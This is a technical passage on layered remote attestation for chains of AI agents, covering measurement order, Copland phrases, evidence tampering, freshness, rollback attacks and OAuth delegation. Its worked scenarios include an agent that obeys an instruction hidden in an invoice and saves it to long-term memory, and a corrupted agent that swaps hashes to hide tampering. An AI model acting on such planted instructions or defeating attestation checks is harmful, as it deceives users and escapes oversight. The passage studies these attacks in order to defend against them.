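$D^2(o) = D^1(D^1(o))$ contains whatever must be sound for measurements of the components in $D^1(o)$ to be reliable. For B's agent program, $D^1$ contains the scanner and the kernel beneath it. If the monitor inspects both, $D^2$ contains the monitor. A measurement of $o$ is *well supported* if the root makes it, or if every component in $D^1(o)$ has already been measured. Measuring from the bottom up means making only well-supported measurements.

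Suppose that a component other than the root makes a well-supported measurement of $o$. The result is clean although $o$ is corrupt, and no other measurement reveals a problem. Rowe's first theorem states that at least one of two things must have happened:

- *A recent corruption*: the attacker corrupted a component in $D^1(o)$ after its own measurement and before the measurement of $o$.
- *A deep corruption*: the attacker corrupted a component in $D^2(o)$ at any time before the measurement of $o$.

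The proof uses the fact that, in the model, a sound measurer in a sound environment always detects corruption. Since the measurement missed the corruption of $o$, some component $x$ in $D^1(o)$ was corrupt at the time. An earlier measurement of $x$ had come out clean. If $x was sound at that point, the attacker corrupted it afterwards, so the corruption is recent. If $x$ was already corrupt, then its measurer or the measurer's environment was corrupt too. Those components are in $D^2(o)$, so the corruption is deep.

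What counts as a "recent" corruption depends on the time between two measurements. If the monitor inspects the scanner after the verifier sends a nonce, and the verifier rejects any answer that takes more than ten seconds, the attacker has less than ten seconds to corrupt the scanner after the inspection. If the monitor inspected the scanner only at boot, a "recent" corruption could be a month old. "Deep" means only that the corrupted component is further down the chain of dependence. Rowe notes that the phrase "recent or deep" is most apt when the components further down are also harder to corrupt.

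His example is a company gateway that asks each machine for a virus scan before letting it onto the network. Before the scan, one component must measure the virus checker and another must measure the kernel. If the kernel is measured after the scan, an attacker can use a kernel corrupted long ago to hide the malware, then repair the kernel before it is measured.

The model assumes that sound measurers catch everything, which favors the defender and which Rowe says is untrue of most systems. It also assumes that a corrupt measurer or environment can always produce a clean result. This favors the attacker, because faking a virus scan may be hard even for someone who controls the kernel.

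Thomas and colleagues applied the layered approach to a machine that rewrites and filters email between a restricted network and a more open one. Attestation reduced performance by only about 1.3 percent. One of the tools they describe, LKIM, re-measures a running Linux kernel. This doesn't require knowing how an attacker got in, because an attacker who wants to stay in control has to make lasting changes, and there are relatively few places to make them.

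### Showing the order to a distant verifier

A distant verifier can't watch the measurements happen, so the evidence has to show their order. Rowe studied how to do this with a TPM. Software can change a TPM's register only by *extending* it, which replaces the old contents $u$ with $\mathrm{Hash}(v, u)$ for a new value $v$. The TPM then signs the contents together with the verifier's nonce to produce a *quote*.

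In the simplest arrangement, the monitor and the scanner would share one register. The monitor adds $v_S$, its result for the scanner, and the scanner then adds $v_P$, its result for the agent program. The final contents depend on the order in which the results were added, but not on which component added them. Because the acceptable results are not secret, a corrupted scanner can add both itself, and the verifier will see the same contents as if the monitor had done its work.

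Giving each program its own register prevents this impersonation but loses the order of measurement. The quote lists the contents of two registers, but nothing shows which one changed first.

Rowe's solution is to nest the quotes:

$$Q_1 = [\,n,\ v_S\,]_{\mathrm{TPM}} \qquad\qquad Q_2 = [\,n,\ (Q_1,\ v_P)\,]_{\mathrm{TPM}}$$

Here $n$ is the nonce and the brackets stand for the TPM's signature. After the monitor records $v_S$, the TPM issues $Q_1$. The scanner adds $Q_1$ and then $v_P$ to its own register, and the TPM issues $Q_2$. Since nobody can forge $Q_1$, the scanner must have recorded $v_P$ after the monitor recorded $v_S$.

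However, the order of recording can differ from the order of measuring. The scanner could have inspected the agent program first and waited for $Q_1$ before recording the result. Rowe therefore assumes that sound components record only their latest measurement of a target, and that they measure the target again whenever another component has re-measured something the result depends on. The second assumption requires some signal between layers. Rowe thinks a tightly controlled system could enforce both rules, but that they would be difficult to implement on a more ordinary one.

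Under these assumptions, his second theorem shows that if the records are in bottom-up order and look clean, each record reflects a well-supported measurement, unless the attacker carried out a recent or deep corruption. The third theorem starts from the quotes, which are all the verifier has. If they are nested in bottom-up order and show no corruption, every measurement followed the ones that support it, unless there was a recent or deep corruption. Faking the order therefore gains the attacker nothing, because it requires the same kind of corruption as escaping detection by measurements made in the right order.

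This scheme gives each measuring component its own register. Hardware TPMs typically have 24 registers and only five levels of access, so Rowe relies on virtual TPMs that can have more. In the example chain, B could use the TDX registers that software can update at run time, but A would need something like Omega's virtual TPM.

### Copland

Thomas and colleagues point out that RFC 9334 doesn't cover which combinations of evidence make sense, or in what order to collect them. *Orchestrating Layered Attestations* (Ramsdell, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) introduced Copland, a language for expressing both. Statements in Copland are called *phrases*, and they refer to *places*. A place is anything that can respond to an attestation request, from a small device to a complex Linux system. The table uses the notation of *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2023).

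| Phrase | Instruction |
|---|---|
| $m\ q\ t$ | Use the measuring program $m$ on target $t$ at place $q$ |
| $@_q[c]$ | Ask place $q$ to carry out $c$ |
| $c_1 \to c_2$ | Carry out $c_1$, then pass its evidence to $c_2$ |
| $c_1 -\!<\!-\ c_2$ | Carry out $c_1$, then $c_2$, without passing evidence between them |
| $c_1 -\!\sim\!-\ c_2$ | Carry out both, in parallel if convenient |
| $!$ | Sign the evidence with this place's key |
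| $\#$ | Hash the evidence |

The correct order for the monitor and the scanner looks like this, with $M$ for the monitor's protected area and $B$ for the rest of the machine:

$$@_M\big[\,\mathsf{monitor}\ B\ \mathsf{scanner} \to\ !\ \to @_B[\,\mathsf{scanner}\ B\ \mathsf{agent} \to\ !\,]\,\big]$$

The monitor inspects the scanner, signs the result and sends it to the scanner. The scanner inspects the agent program, adds its own result and signs both. The evidence is nested like Rowe's quotes and has the form $\{v_P,\ \{v_S\}_M\}_B$, where $\{\dots\}_X$ means that $X$ signed the contents.

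Places can also be different computers. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (Petz and Alexander, 2020) describes a machine that has to show it is free of viruses. Its virus checker depends on a remote server for up-to-date virus signatures, so the machine requests evidence from that server and includes it in its own evidence.

The same pattern works for the example chain. Suppose each TEE contains a checking program, $\mathsf{chk}$, that hashes something the launch measurement missed. On C this is the set of access rules for the database, on B the model weights, and on A the list of agents that A accepts. With $U$ for the user, and leaving out the nonce, one possible phrase is

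$$*U:\ @_A\Big[\,@_B\big[\,@_C[\,\mathsf{chk}\ C\ \mathsf{rules}\,] \to \mathsf{chk}\ B\ \mathsf{weights}\,\big] \to \mathsf{chk}\ A\ \mathsf{list}\,\Big]$$

The user asks A, which asks B, which asks C. C hashes its access rules and replies to B. B hashes its weights, adds the result and replies to A, which does the same and replies to the user. She receives, in outline,

$$\big(v_A,\ (v_B,\ (v_C))\big)$$

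The innermost value is the oldest. Copland also labels each value with the program that took the measurement, the target and the place. The user can work out the labels and nesting from the phrase before she sends it, so she needs only the three hashes from the reply. If B left out C's result, the evidence would have the wrong shape and she would notice.

A phrase is useful only if machines follow it. Ramsdell and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove that any execution under Copland's step-by-step rules respects the order that the phrase specifies. Petz and Alexander wrote a compiler and a virtual machine for Copland in Coq and verified them against these rules. They assume what happens on a remote machine, so their proof does not show that B's company runs the phrase that A sends it.

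Software can also search a phrase for weaknesses. Rowe, Ramsdell and Kretz (2021), in *Automated Trust Analysis of Copland Specifications for Layered Attestations*, used a program called Chase to find every way an attacker could corrupt parts of a system without the attestation detecting it. In an example from *Semantics, languages and tools for layered attestation*, the analyst assumes that the attacker never corrupts the protective layer beneath the operating system and corrupts nothing during the attestation. Chase then finds no successful attack, as "recent or deep" would suggest.

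### Who can change evidence on its way

A correct measurement can be useless if someone changes the result before it reaches the verifier. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* compares the problem to a criminal investigation, where the court wants to know who handled an exhibit between the crime scene and the trial.

*Tampering*, in the sense used there, happens when a sound measurement finds a corrupted component and another component further along replaces that result with a clean one. It differs from forgery, where the measurer makes up a result, and from an attack after the measurement, where the original result was clean and correct.

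In the motivating example, a protected program measures a virus checker and gives the result to the virus checker, which then scans the system and sends both results to the verifier. If the virus checker is corrupt, it can change the only evidence of its corruption before sending it.

The model gives each place a signing key that all components at that place, and no others, can use. A component at place $p$ can therefore tamper undetected with a result it receives if no other place has signed that result along the way. A signature from $p$ doesn't prevent this, because the component can change the result and sign it again.

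Suppose someone has altered C's access rules so that C copies every query to an outside address. C's checking program is sound and reports the hash of the altered rules. The attacker also controls B, which replaces this hash with the approved one before replying to A. The encrypted connection between B and C doesn't help, because it protects the hash only until it reaches B. Nor does C's SGX report, which B can forward unchanged, because the rules are not part of the launch measurement. The model gives the following results for a single signature at different points:

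| Signature | Who can change C's result unnoticed |
|---|---|
| None | A, B and C |
| A signs before replying to the user | A, B and C |
| B signs before replying to A | B and C |
| C signs before replying to B | C only |

The last three rows have the same number of signatures, but only the arrangement in the last row protects the user against B. A's signature shows only what A received, though the user may find it reassuring because A is the agent she knows. C's hardware report also has to include a hash of C's signing key, or B could pass off its own key as C's.

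The researchers also considered sending a second copy of the evidence by another route. For example, C could send its result directly to the user's verifier as well as to B. An attacker would then have to change both copies, which may mean corrupting another component. The extra copy adds little if the second route is easy to corrupt.

They prove that signatures can't remove every opportunity. Between the moment C's checking program produces the hash and the moment C signs it, other software at C can change it. The best possible result is to confine tampering to the place that made the measurement, and the researchers give a procedure that rewrites any Copland phrase to achieve this. It adds a signature just before evidence leaves a place, but only if the existing signatures are not enough. For the example chain, it adds three:

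$$*U:\ @_A\Big[\,@_B\big[\,@_C[\,\mathsf{chk}\ C\ \mathsf{rules} \to\ !\,] \to \mathsf{chk}\ B\ \mathsf{weights} \to\ !\,\big] \to \mathsf{chk}\ A\ \mathsf{list} \to\ !\,\Big]$$

The user now receives $\{v_A,\ \{v_B,\ \{v_C\}_C\}_B\}_A$. They checked the definitions and proofs in Coq.

A deployer can reduce the remaining risk by dividing a machine into several places. If B's checking program shares a virtual machine and a signing key with the agent program, a hijacked agent program can change the hash of the weights and sign it. It can't do this if the checking program runs in the monitor's protected area and has its own key. The phrase for the monitor and the scanner uses the same separation.

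### From layers to agents

The results about custody carry over fairly well to a chain of agents. A, B and C run on separate machines with separate keys, so they fit the definition of places, and the proofs hold even though different companies own them.

Rowe's results are harder to apply, even within one machine, because they assume that a sound measurer detects corruption in whatever it measures. A scanner that compared hashes would have passed the copy of B that obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice, because that copy was not corrupt in any way the scanner could detect. The attacker therefore deceived the user without a recent or a deep corruption.

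Agents on separate machines do not form layers, because A does not inspect B's memory or provide the environment in which B runs. If an outside verifier collects hardware reports from all three agents, none of those reports supports another in Rowe's sense, so the theorem gives no reason to collect them in a particular order.

The order also matters if the user relies on A's verdict about B, because A's check then serves as a measurement, and a corrupted A can approve anything. The user should appraise A before A checks B, and A should appraise B before B checks C. If A checks B in the morning and the user appraises A only in the afternoon, A's company could run an altered A first, have it approve a bad B, and relaunch the proper version at noon with the verdict already saved. The user would find a sound A and a favourable verdict, just as the monitor found a sound scanner.

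If the measurements are taken in the right order, "recent or deep" still holds, but it gives less assurance than it did for a single machine. An attacker who deceives the user about C must have corrupted B after A's check, or corrupted A or something beneath the agents. On one machine, the deeper component is usually smaller and better protected. A is not smaller or better protected than B, and it may well be easier to attack because it reads untrusted text. Rowe's model also excludes cycles of measurement, so it doesn't cover two agents that each rely on their own check of the other.

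Rowe left open what happens when different organisations administer the components. He was thinking of cloud computing, where the provider runs the lower layers and customers may bring their own measuring tools, so the verifier has to negotiate an attestation under several policies. Copland can express the offers in such a negotiation. Ramsdell and colleagues describe a verifier that proposes one phrase and an attester that answers with another, for example one that replaces a slow new measurement with a stored result. If the attester doesn't want the verifier to see a result, they can agree on a third party to appraise it. But a phrase for the whole chain contains instructions for three companies, and each has to accept its part. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues add that Copland relies on the device or the verifier already having the code to process each layer's evidence, which is a difficult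 requirement for companies with different hardware.

Thomas and colleagues advise designers to restrict interactions so that the attested properties depend only on limited, predictable and measurable parts of the system. Their email filter follows this advice by running four stages in a fixed order. B's unplanned call to a currency service departs from it. No phrase the user wrote beforehand would include the service, so she doesn't know what shape the evidence should have. If C and the currency service sign their evidence, B can't change it but can still withhold it.

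B could write the phrase for each new service when it decides to make the call. The agent under suspicion would then choose how to check the next one, and might leave out a signature or ask for measurements in a weak order. The user's firm could guard against this, because the search for weaknesses and the procedure for adding signatures both need only the phrase and can be done before anyone runs it. A's code could reject B's answer unless every phrase B used had passed those two tests. A would still need a way to find out which services B had called.

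## How freshness is kept along a chain

Even checks made in the right order become less reliable as they age. A may appraise B correctly at 9 a.m. and send it the user's question at 5 p.m., when B may be running something else. Birkholz and colleagues count evidence or a result as *fresh* if its claims still reflect the attester's latest state and the verifier used the latest appraisal policy, endorsements and reference values. A result can therefore go out of date even if the machine hasn't changed, for instance because AMD has announced a flaw in its firmware.

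No check can fully guarantee freshness, because the machine or the policy may change right afterward. In practice, each policy sets a maximum age, and anything older counts as stale.

### Stale evidence and replayed evidence

In a *replay*, somebody presents a message a second time as if it were new. Preventing replays does not make evidence fresh. If B stores a report from C for a day and then presents it for the first time, the report is a day old even though nobody has replayed it. A replayed message can also be recent. An attacker who copies a request and resends it two seconds later may get C to act twice on authority that is still valid.

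Donno and colleagues check the two properties separately in their reimbursement workflow. An agent that forwards a request creates a new nonce for it, so a verifier can't tell from the last hop's nonce how old the authority behind the request is. They did not test simultaneous duplicates, or whether the record of used nonces survives a restart. A verifier that loses this record may accept an old message again.

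The age of evidence has two parts. Let $t_m$ be the time of the measurement, $t_s$ the time when the hardware signed it, and $t_u$ the time when somebody relies on it:

$$t_u - t_m = (t_s - t_m) + (t_u - t_s)$$

If A started 30 days ago, its AMD report contains a 30-day-old launch measurement, even if the processor signed the report a second ago. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values are still accurate when it signs them, but A's Secure Processor does not measure the machine again after launch.

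### Clocks, nonces and epochs

RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish when an attester produced its evidence. With *synchronised clocks*, the attester signs a timestamp and the verifier compares it with its own clock, allowing for some difference. This needs no extra messages. However, Birkholz and colleagues note that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, where the machine's owner may control it. C's company could set the clock an hour ahead, obtain a signed report, then alter C's software and present the report as new for the next hour.

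With a *nonce*, only the challenger has to keep time. If B sends C a nonce at time $t_n$ and finds it in C's signed report, the hardware must have signed after $t_n$, so

$$t_u - t_s < t_u - t_n$$

The challenger needs an extra round trip and has to remember each nonce until the answer arrives. The nonce also doesn't limit the age of the measurement. If B trusts C's software to correctly report $t_s - t_m$, the time between measurement and signing, B can add that to the age of the signature to get the age of the measurement.

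With *epoch identifiers*, a distributor periodically sends the same value to every participant. Attesters include the latest value in their evidence, and verifiers accept the evidence if that value belongs to the current epoch or, usually, one of the last few. Many users can then share one report. If a new epoch starts every 60 seconds and verifiers accept the latest two, evidence can be almost 120 seconds old, plus any delay in delivering the identifiers.

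Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter the distributor's messages might hold everyone in one epoch forever. Signatures prevent that, and recipients can check for missing or reordered identifiers, but an attacker can still delay the messages. A verifier that hasn't received the new epoch's identifier may accept old evidence from a machine that an attacker has since taken over.

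*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft still in progress, proposes a standard format for these identifiers. It defines seven types, including timestamps, counters and random-looking values. A marker can also replace a nonce, although fetching one takes more work than generating a random number.

| Method | What three companies would need | Main weakness in a chain |
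|---|---|---|
| Synchronised clocks | A trustworthy clock for each agent and an agreed margin of error | An owner who controls the clock can post-date evidence |
| Nonces | A way for each challenge to reach every agent | An extra round trip at each hop, and users can't share reports |
| Epoch identifiers | One distributor that all three trust | Evidence can be several epochs old, and delayed identifiers hide its age |

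The methods can be combined. Two parties can use a nonce to work out the difference between their clocks and then rely on timestamps.

### Passing a nonce down the chain

If the user sends a nonce $n$ to A and gets it back in A's report, she knows that A's processor signed the report after she chose $n$. C never received $n$, so she learns nothing about when C's hardware signed its report. A could attach last week's report from C to its own new one.

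To extend the freshness check to C, A must pass $n$ to B, and B must pass it to C. Each machine must include $n$ in its own signed report, and the user or her verifier must see those reports, because A's assurance that C returned the right nonce is only another summary.

Sharing one nonce causes a problem for the agents in the middle. A also needs proof that B's report is recent, but A did not choose $n$ and can't tell whether the user gave it to B yesterday. Richardson and colleagues recognise that nonces from different verifiers can conflict. The March 2026 version of their draft has a section for candidate solutions but doesn't list any yet.

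One possible solution is to combine the nonces. A chooses a random number $r_A$, B chooses $r_B$, and they compute

$$n_B = \mathrm{Hash}(n,\ r_A) \qquad\qquad n_C = \mathrm{Hash}(n_B,\ r_B)$$

A's report contains $n$, B's contains $n_B$ and C's contains $n_C$. Each report also contains the key that protects against relay attacks. The agents return $r_A$ and $r_B$ with the reports so that the user can recompute $n_B$ and $n_C$. Because $n_C$ depends on $n$, C's hardware can't have signed it before the user chose $n$. A and B get the same assurance from $r_A$ and $r_B$, which they chose themselves.

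This prevents users from sharing a report, so 1,000 users would need 1,000 reports from C. It also gives the user a looser limit on the report's age in a long job. If B first calls C an hour after the user sent $n$, she can conclude only that the signature on C's report is less than an hour old. B can calculate a tighter limit from the time it chose $r_B$, but the user has to trust B to report it correctly.

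### Which verifier checks

When several verifiers share the work, Deshpande and colleagues assign the freshness check to one of them. This is the lead verifier in the hierarchical pattern and the first verifier to receive the evidence in the cascaded pattern. That verifier must pass the nonce, timestamp or epoch identifier to the others, and they must return it with their results so that the final result can be compared with the original challenge.

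These rules do not guarantee that every component's evidence is fresh. Suppose A collects the reports on all three agents, adds the user's nonce and signs the bundle. The lead verifier finds the right nonce under A's signature and correctly concludes that A assembled the bundle recently, but C's report inside it could still be a week old. C's verifier has received the nonce and could look for it in the report, but the draft does not explicitly require each component's evidence to contain it. Richardson and colleagues allow a lead attester's signature to cover a nonce broadcast to all the parts, so a part's evidence could also be old unless that part signs the nonce too.

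Even a single verifier can omit a freshness check. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, describes such a case in Veraison, an open-source verifier with a separate module for each type of evidence. Veraison's common code sends out a nonce and copies it into the attestation result, but relies on the modules to compare it with the nonce in the evidence. Both TPM modules omitted this comparison. Sokolov took a valid quote from an emulated TPM and submitted it again in a new session, and Veraison approved it. The result contained the new session's nonce, so a relying party might well have thought that Veraison had checked it.

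Sokolov tested one of the two modules this way and found the omission in the other by reading its source code. Three modules for other platforms, including AMD SEV-SNP, compared the nonces. The fix was one line of code that makes the quote's nonce available and a short policy that compares it with the expected one. With both in place, the same quote passed in its own session and failed in a new one. In July 2026, a Veraison maintainer approved a change that makes the nonce available and adds replay tests but does not include the policy.

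### How staleness adds up

Suppose the user submits her question at time 0, and every agent follows its own policy:

| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −240 | B checks C and stores the result for 300 seconds |
| 0 | The user submits her question |
| 10 | A challenges B and appraises its evidence |
| 20 | The user challenges A and appraises its evidence |
| 50 | C reads the invoice database for B |

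If each agent signs its evidence as soon as it receives a challenge, A's evidence is 30 seconds old when C acts and B's is 40 seconds old. C's is 290 seconds old, and B may go on using it for another 10 seconds. If C's company installed altered access rules at −200, neither of the later challenges would reveal it. A user who accepts evidence up to a minute old would think that the chain met her standard, unless somebody told her the age of C's evidence. (The order is poor too, since A checked B before the user checked A.)

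The example has only one stored result. Staleness can grow further if A stores B's statement that C passed, and the user's firm stores A's statement in turn. Suppose each of them keeps what it receives for $W$ seconds. B may pass on its result when it is almost $W$ seconds old. A then keeps it for another $W$, and the firm for another $W$ after that. With $k$ such caches, the evidence at the bottom can reach an age of

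$$\underbrace{W + W + \dots + W}_{k} = kW$$

With three caches of 300 seconds each, data can be 15 minutes old even though no party kept it for more than five. If the parties compare timestamps from different machines, any disagreement between their clocks adds to this.

The growth comes from restarting the countdown at each hop, and the parties can prevent it by passing on the original time. Each summary would state when the oldest evidence behind it was signed, and everyone would reject it $W$ seconds after that time. The limit is then $W$ plus clock error for a chain of any length. C or its verifier has to sign the time, because otherwise a dishonest B could make an old result look new. The *Epoch Markers* draft similarly requires that results attesters carry themselves stay bound to the marker in the evidence, so that later recipients can judge their age.

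### What can change after the check

Ritz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) state in the definitions of *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* that evidence does not cover the attester's state at any later time. Attacks that exploit the interval between checking that state and relying on it are called *time-of-check to time-of-use* attacks. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes one in which a compromised machine answers a challenge with a recording of its original code. A nonce makes the recording useless, but the machine can still give an accurate answer and change a second later.

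This interval matters more for an agent than for most web services, because an agent changes as it works. Suppose B passes attestation at 9:00. At 9:05, it reloads the description of C's database tool, which C's company has just rewritten. At 9:10, it reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction to always list a certain customer as having paid on time, and saves the instruction in its long-term memory.

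Attesting B again at ten o'clock would reveal the new tool description only if B's measured software hashes each description as it loads and the verifier has a reference value for that description. It would not reveal the saved instruction, because the verifier has no reference value for B's memory. B's deployer could remove the instruction by having B start every task with an empty memory, but B would also lose everything useful it had learned.

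### Fresh evidence about an old state

An attacker can also return an agent to an earlier state, which is called a *rollback attack*. TEEs protect running memory, but an agent that restarts has to read its saved state from a disk that the machine's owner usually controls. *Chimera* (2026), a study of confidential systems that keep several machines in agreement, notes that current TEEs do not guarantee that an application resumes in the state it was in before an interruption. An attacker who controls the operating system can supply old data.

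*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes rollbacks of a running application from those that involve a restart. A running application can keep a record of the disk's contents in protected memory and use it to detect old data. The attacker can avoid this by crashing the TEE, which erases the record, and restoring an old copy of the disk before the restart. The application can't distinguish this from an ordinary crash. If it limits users to ten password attempts, for example, the attacker can repeat this after every ten and keep guessing.

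In the example chain, suppose C keeps a list of withdrawn credentials on its disk. The user's firm withdraws one of B's credentials in the morning. At noon, C's company crashes C and restores the previous day's copy of the disk. When B challenges C, B receives the right measurement, a valid signature and the nonce it just sent. But C still accepts the withdrawn credential, because the restored list doesn't include it.

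The standard defence is a *monotonic counter*, a hardware counter that software can increase but never decrease. Each time C saves its state, it adds one to the counter and stores the new value with the data. After a restart, it refuses to load data whose stored value is lower than the counter's. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) points out that this can fail when an application moves to another machine and its hardware counter stays behind. The paper's system, TALOS, transfers the counter's value with the application's state and stops the application if the value does not load correctly.

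Providers have also built their own defences. *Rollbaccine* lists Signal, whose key-recovery service uses a modified protocol to keep copies of its data on several machines, and confidential computing products from Google, Microsoft and Amazon that check the disk for changes. A user two hops away would still need to know which of these defences C uses.

### How often to attest again

The simplest policy is to attest once per connection. The IETF requires its TLS attestation working group to allow this, so that each new connection can have fresh evidence and results. But a connection between two agents may stay open for days, so Ritz and colleagues also allow *re-attestation*, in which the attester produces new evidence during an existing session.

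The 1.16 seconds per attestation from the EnclaveX tests allow a rough cost estimate. Suppose A calls B 200 times during a one-hour session:

| When A attests B | Attestations | Added time | Greatest age of B's signed report at a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per session | 1 | 1.2 seconds | 1 hour |
| Every five minutes | 12 | 14 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Before every call | 200 | 232 seconds | About 1 second |

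Nearly four minutes may be acceptable to cautious users, since language models are slow anyway. But the figures are for producing new signatures, and the underlying software may have measured the model long ago. Hashing the model again each time would take much longer. Omega needed 15.6 seconds to attest a model, on different hardware, and at that rate 200 repetitions would take 52 minutes.

A third possibility is to attest again only when something changes, which requires a reliable way to detect changes. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) analyses a design in which hardware records the time $t_{\mathrm{LMT}}$ of the last modification to the attested memory and includes it in the evidence. A verifier interested in the period since $t_0$ accepts the evidence only if

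$$t_{\mathrm{LMT}} < t_0$$

One check then covers the whole period up to the attestation. Malware that arrived after $t_0$ and removed itself just before the check would still have changed the recorded time. The accompanying proof shows that an attacker who could avoid changing it could also break the underlying attestation scheme.

The rule would suit B's code and model weights, which should stay constant, but not its conversation and memory, which change with every task. The machines in the example chain don't have such a record, but B could approximate it by adding a hash to one of TDX's run-time registers whenever it loads a tool or an adapter. A would then see that something had changed, as long as the software that updates the register was sound.

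Experiments with simulated road traffic suggest that the interval between attestations can matter as much as their speed. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer for a green light. The computer has to show that its software is intact, but it renews this evidence only at intervals. A request is approved only if the evidence is good and recent enough, and the decision arrives before the vehicle does. The vehicle's movements were simulated, but the attestation ran on a real TPM.

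Without attestation delays, the model approved requests at every combination of distance, speed and evidence age. With measured delays included, a quarter of the combinations failed, all because the evidence was too old. Changing the interval within the permitted range had about as much effect as making the decisions five times slower. Part of the result follows from the policy Nikou and colleagues chose, which set the maximum age of evidence equal to the time left before the deadline. Evidence collected before a request is always older than the time spent on the decision, so under this policy any late decision also fails because its evidence is too old.

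Their system also labels each refusal as failed integrity, stale evidence or a late decision. If agents did the same, A could ask for a new report and continue when B's evidence is merely stale, but stop when a measurement is wrong. C could also set different age limits for different requests, such as accepting five-minute-old evidence for reading invoices but requiring a new challenge before deleting any.

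### Withdrawing a result

Suppose C's company discovers a serious flaw in the current version of C and withdraws its measurement from the list of reference values at noon. C's verifier still approves that version until it next updates its list. B may already hold a favourable result, A may have stored a summary of it, and the user's firm may have stored A's. If the verifier updates its list every $R$ seconds, the withdrawal can take up to

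$$R + kW$$

to reach the last party. With hourly updates and three nested caches of five minutes, the delay is up to 75 minutes.

Firmware withdrawal works similarly. AMD or Intel announces that a version is unsafe, and every verifier has to raise the minimum version in its policy. If an attestation key leaks, the manufacturer revokes its certificate, and the verifier has to check for revocation when it validates the certificate chain.

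RFC 9334 defines no message a verifier could use to tell relying parties that it has withdrawn a result. The verifier could issue a new, unfavourable result, but in the passport model the attester carries its own results and has little reason to present a bad one. A relying party that uses a background check for every decision learns of the change as soon as the verifier does. In a chain, C's verifier may know that B asked about C, but it usually won't know about A or the user, so a warning reaches them only if B and A pass it on.

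A shared record that agents can check would remove that dependence. Forough and colleagues report that BlockA2A, for example, revokes agents' capabilities through programs on a blockchain. This covers permissions, not attestation results, and an agent still has to check the ledger before it acts. An epoch distributor could also start a new epoch as soon as somebody reports a flaw, and every older result would become stale once verifiers stopped accepting previous epochs. All the agents would then need new evidence at once, which might overload their verifiers.

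Short lifetimes are simpler, but they make the chain depend more on its verifiers being available. Suppose B renews each result halfway through its lifetime $W$. B can then withstand any outage of C's verifier shorter than $W/2$, because it still has a valid result. With a lifetime of one day, B can withstand an outage of up to 12 hours but may rely on a withdrawn result for up to a day. A five-minute lifetime reduces that limit to five minutes, but B can then withstand an outage of only two and a half minutes.

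Without caching, an outage at any verifier stops the chain. If each of three verifiers is available 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three are available 99.7 percent of the time. The chain would be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 for a single verifier.

If B continues with an expired result until the verifier returns, which may seem reasonable for a harmless request, an attacker who controls a machine with a withdrawn measurement has a good reason to knock the verifier offline. If B refuses, the same attack stops the work but does not expose the invoices.

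## Who delegated what, and which agent produced the output

Suppose the user has sound, recent evidence about all three machines but finds a customer on the list who paid on time. That evidence does not show whether anyone authorised B to query C, what limits applied to the query, which agent released the wrong entry, or what inputs that agent used.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two separate graphs when tracing such a problem. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can flow. C belongs in both, because B needs permission to use it and B's model reads the text it returns. A credential can stop B from opening the wrong table, but it can't stop a comment in the right table from influencing B's answer.

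### Token exchange and its record of actors

OAuth, the usual standard for delegated permission on the web, lets a person give a program access to her account at another service without sharing her password. An *authorization server* issues the program a token with a *scope*, a list of what the holder may do.

C usually doesn't accept the token that A sends to B. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines *token exchange*, in which B trades that token for one that C accepts. B sends the authorization server the token it received, adds a token that identifies B, names C as the target and asks for a scope. The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token.

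Under *impersonation*, the new token identifies only the user, so C can't tell B from the user. Under *delegation*, it names the user as the subject and B as the current actor, and it can list A inside B's entry as an earlier actor. Longer chains nest more entries this way, with the oldest actor innermost.

This names the earlier actors, but C must consider only the token's main claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". If C's company has banned A after an incident but has no complaint about B, the specification does not let C refuse the request because A is in the history. The authorization server writes that history, so A and B haven't signed it.

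Scope is also hard to follow over several hops. Depending on its policy, the server may issue a narrower token than the one it received. C sees only the last token, so it cannot compare that token's scope with the scope of earlier ones. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the user's firm withdraws A's token, B's token for C may keep working until it expires. None of the claims that Jones and colleagues define holds the purpose of a request, so the token carries the words "last quarter" only if somebody has defined a scope for them.

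Two Internet-Drafts, both works in progress, respond to these gaps. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent actors across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose that each workflow keep one identifier throughout. In the stronger versions of their design, every actor signs a proof of its own step, and each token carries a running commitment to the steps so far. The receiver of a request can also sign a statement that it accepted responsibility for the request.

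Companies may not want to reveal the whole path, so Prasad and colleagues let them disclose all the actors, some of them, or only the current one. If they disclose only the current one, C again can't apply a rule about who came before B. The draft also treats the safety of what the agents send each other as out of scope.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

A *capability token* carries its own limits, so C can check them without asking an authorization server. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, presents a protocol that uses such tokens for agents on MCP and A2A. For chains of several hops, it relies on an existing format called Biscuit, in which each holder can append a signed block but cannot change earlier ones. For the invoice question, the token might grow like this:

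1. The user's system signs a block that lets A read invoices and send email, spend up to $5 and allow at most three delegations, all within 30 minutes.
2. A appends a block that lets B read invoices and spend up to $1, with the reason "late payments, last quarter".
3. B presents both blocks to C. After finishing, B may append a block with a hash of its result and the cost.

C checks every signature and evaluates the rules in all the blocks together. If B appends a block that restores permission to send email, the check fails because that block contradicts A's. A can narrow the token without contacting the user's system. An ordinary signed token can't be narrowed this way because any change breaks its signature. Macaroons, an older format, also let holders narrow a token, but anyone who can check a macaroon has the secret needed to forge one.

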